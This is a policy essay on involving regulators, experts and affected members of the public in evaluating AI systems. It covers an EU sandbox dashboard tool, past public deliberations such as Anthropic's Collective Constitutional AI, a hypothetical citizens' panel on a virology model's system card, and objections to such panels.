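The EU AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops or tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision. At a research institute in Luxembourg, Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues built a tool for these sandboxes, which they present in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026). In their view, the people in a sandbox have plenty of information and expertise but no shared way of making sense of it. They took the idea of a boundary negotiating artifact from Charlotte Lee, who had watched a museum team argue over a concept map.

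They give the example of a system that detects objects with 99% accuracy. That may be good enough for a security camera that sends alerts, but it would be unacceptable for a self-driving car that has to notice pedestrians. An engineer can confirm the accuracy figure, but someone who knows how the system will be used has to judge whether it is good enough.

The company first describes its system, including its purpose, its users and how people oversee it, and the tool turns the answers into a structured system card. Technical experts then pick suitable tests and checklists from a shared catalogue. The company or the experts run the tests, and the results go onto a dashboard where the regulator can read them and everyone can comment. A tamper-proof log records every change, so a company can't quietly drop a test that went badly. The tool then generates a report that highlights the failed cases,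 and the regulator evaluates the results and publishes whatever is relevant and not confidential.

The researchers developed the tool in three rounds. They first explained the concept to ten people at a technology conference. Only the technical ones really understood it, so the researchers planned a simpler route through the results for regulators. They then showed a working prototype to 40 people at an AI festival and to 60 more, including national regulators, at a workshop. These people still found it aimed at engineers, and pointed out that many companies would need only light checks. The third version added checklists and the opening questionnaire, and about 70 technical and non-technical people at the next edition of the first conference received it well.

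This is weak evidence that the tool helps anyone interpret a result. Visitors to a demonstration gave their opinions of a prototype, and the researchers worked from their own notes of the discussions. Confidentiality agreements keep them from publishing quotations or details of particular cases. Nobody has yet studied the tool in a live sandbox, and Landa-Oregi and colleagues leave that to future work. Such a study would have to show that a regulator and a company understand a test result better with the dashboard than without it, not just that they like it.

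The sandbox dashboard is designed for companies, technical experts and regulators, but not for the people the system will affect. A car that detects pedestrians with 99% accuracy would miss ten in every thousand. A wheelchair user would want to know whether those ten were mostly people in wheelchairs, which the dashboard's current users might not think to ask. Adding affected people as a fourth kind of user would be easy, but getting companies to agree would be harder because the products they bring into a sandbox are unfinished.

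Experts already interpret evidence together on a much larger scale in the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chaired the 2026 edition, which came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and several international bodies nominated members of an advisory panel. The experts controlled the contents. Where they disagreed, for instance over how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, the report describes the disagreement instead of presenting a compromise. That makes it more useful than a forced consensus, because a minister can see which conclusions are safe to rely on.

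Its authors deliberately recommend no policies. They try to establish what researchers have measured and what the results show, and they leave governments to decide what level of risk is acceptable. It makes sense to rely on experts for the first two questions, although a patient may notice a gap that they miss. Readers can't learn from it whether people with weakened immune systems would accept a particular risk, because nobody asked them.

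### Public deliberations and what became of them

Companies and governments have occasionally asked ordinary people what to do about AI. Three examples differ in size, in what participants had to work with and in what happened afterwards:

| | Participants | What they worked with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Briefing papers, small-group discussion and sessions with experts | Advice on principles for chatbots |
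| Anthropic and CIP, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Each other's written statements, without discussion | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | Three weekends of meetings with experts | A report to European policymakers |

Meta's community forum was a deliberative poll, run by James Fishkin's group at Stanford along the lines of America in One Room. In each country, most participants thought a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, and could behave in a human-like way, as long as it told people. The forum's link to Meta's decisions was weak. Meta published the results and treated them as advice, and no public account seems to trace a particular product change to them. Participants considered general principles, so they never saw a test result or had to decide whether a model was safe enough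 to release.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, is old by the field's standards, but it went further than most later projects in using the public's views to train a model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles. It and CIP asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, using software called Polis. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a public constitution, which shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own, and trained a small model on each. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

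People in that experiment voted without discussing the issues. They fell into two camps on some matters, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the researchers left the divisive statements out. A constitution built this way contains what people already agree on and omits the disputes that most need discussion. The experiment had a small but easily identified effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this project.

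Belgium held its panel while it chaired the Council of the EU in early 2024. The 60 members had time to learn and talk, and they produced recommendations on how Europe should handle AI. But EU negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met, so its members could comment on the law but not change it.

Researchers have also looked for cheaper methods. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) collected lay people's proposals for addressing the harms of generative AI in the media, including who should act, and used language models to condense them into suggestions for policymakers. The policy expert who checked the output was a member of the research team. The Collective Intelligence Project runs a continuing series of deliberations with thousands of people around the world, also with the help of AI, and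 wants the results to inform policy and new benchmarks. Projects like these can show a government what many people think, but they don't oblige anyone to reply to the participants.

### What a deliberation on one system card would need

No one seems to have held a public deliberation on a system card, though each part of the illustration below has a precedent. The illustration uses the invented virology model that scored 44% when experts scored 22%.

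Suppose a regulator convenes 60 people for three weekends, as Belgium did. If 3% of the population has weakened immune systems, a random draw would include about two such people, so the regulator reserves ten places for them and adds some hospital laboratory staff. It asks the panel who should be able to ask the next model about viruses, and which test result would change that answer. Unlike the Belgian panel's question, this one is still open, because the developer hasn't yet set the threshold for the next model.

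The panel first needs a balanced summary of a few pages that gives the developer's main claims, an outside evaluator's comments on each, and a critic's objections. It would include the experts' 22% and explain that the test was on paper. The American forums on the federal budget are a precedent, since a committee with members from across the political spectrum helped write their papers. Ghosh and colleagues built their database of test results to show the same evidence in one mode for researchers and another for policymakers, while keeping it traceable to the original score. They interviewed 10 or 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff about it (their paper gives both figures). Adding a mode for patients would require interviewing patients too.

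It also matters who summarises the material. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, alleging conflicts of interest among the consultancies the Commission hired to help with the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory heard from insiders that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, and found that one of them, Wavestone, had recently won a partner award from Microsoft. A professor of public management told the group that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. For a panel, choosing people without such ties would be simpler.

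The panel also needs some access to confidential evidence. Its members can't read the virology questions, but they can decide what they need to know, such as whether the questions resemble the steps where amateurs usually fail, and send someone they trust to look. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, works like this. In a 2025 letter about another complaint, Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission for documents to inspect and promised not to share confidential ones, even with the complainant, without the Commission's agreement.

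Inspection can also reduce secrecy. In April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked for the documents that the Commission's trade department had exchanged about the proposed AI Act. The European Ombudsman's staff inspected the documents and met officials, who said the Commission had decided to release more of them. The Commission gave the passage of time as its reason, which would be of little help to a panel that has only three weekends for its work.

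After the panel has voted, the developer answers in writing by a fixed date and the regulator publishes the answer. This step is also modelled on Anjinho's letter, in which she asked the Commission for its views on specific questions by 15 January 2026 and said she meant to publish the reply. The Commission has to deal with the Ombudsman because it is a public institution, but a company could ignore a panel unless it had promised to answer or the law required it to. Transluce has a similar arrangement by contract, under which it may publish what access it requested from OpenAI and how OpenAI responded.

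The report should also record dissent. Suppose 41 of the 60 want to give vetted laboratories access and 19, including seven of the ten patients, want to block virology questions for everyone. "The panel favoured vetted access" would be true, but it would hide the most important fact about the vote, that most of the patients disagreed. The International AI Safety Report sets out its experts' disagreements in their own terms, and the panel could do the same by letting the 19 write their own pages. The developer would then have to respond to those pages as well.

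### The case against

The obvious objection to involving affected people is that it takes too long. The Code took more than nine months from the opening meeting to the final text, while new versions of a model sometimes come out a month apart. SecureBio had four days to test Astra. A panel that spent three weekends on every system card could end up discussing models that their developers had already replaced.

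That rules out a panel for every release, but much of what a panel would discuss, such as a threshold or a rule about who may use a dangerous capability, can last for several releases. If the 60 people had decided what result would make them block virology questions, the developer could test the next model against their answer in an afternoon. The threshold would still need revising, for instance when a rival releases a stronger model, so the regulator would have to bring the panel back every year or so. Faster methods mostly save time by cutting out the discussion, as Anthropic's experiment did.

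Developers also object that they can't show the evidence to the public. They're right about attack recipes and training details, and the system of trusted inspectors allows for this. The panel still has to rely on somebody's word, as readers of METR's reviews do, but it gets to choose the questions. METR decided for itself what to look for in Anthropic's risk report, and its staff might never have thought to ask what an immunosuppressed patient would ask. Much of the argument also doesn't depend on secret evidence. People can judge whether a doubled risk of an outbreak is worth 30 lives a year without seeing the virology questions.

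Campaigners object that consultation is often for show. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the drafting of the Code "Potemkin participation". Organisations with one or two staff spent months on the drafting, and the Commission can now say that over 1,000 stakeholders contributed. Outsiders who take part may therefore be worse off than those who stay away, because their presence lends the result authority without changing it.

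Civil society organisations disagreed about whether to stay in the drafting of the Code. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed, and one representative explained that staying let the organisers claim their approval, while leaving risked an even weaker text. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and the decision should depend on whether the organisers can still change anything. Participants can judge some of this in advance. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* suggests that teams ask themselves how the process will allow for disagreement, and whether people can refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves. A participant could also ask whether the organisers must answer in writing and whether the text is still open. By the time of the civil society workshop on the Code, it no longer was. Chatham House wants the AI Office to publish a report on how it designed the process, including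 which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by powerful companies. This would at least help the organisers of the next process.

The last objection concerns legitimacy. People affected by AI already have representatives they elect and can remove, but they did not elect Article 19 or 5Rights and could not vote out a panel of 60 people chosen by lot. If a legislature has decided that developers may set their own thresholds, as California's did, a panel that wants stricter ones is asking to overrule the legislature.

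This is a good argument against giving a panel the final decision, but a weaker one against having a panel at all, because legislatures have handed most of the decisions on AI evaluation to unelected people. Parliament and the member states added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, left those provisions rather underspecified. The 13 experts and the companies' lawyers filled them in. A panel would compete with them for influence, and a legislature could set one up and still reject its report.

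Even elected politicians had trouble influencing the Code. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission of their "great concern" about the third draft, and IAPP reports that politicians who had negotiated the Act pressed the Commission not to let the Code weaken the law. In 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to clarify its position that it has the power only to approve or reject the Code as a whole, not to assess individual elements. If that position is correct, particular clauses could be changed only during drafting, when members of Parliament, like the charities, had to ask for changes by letter.
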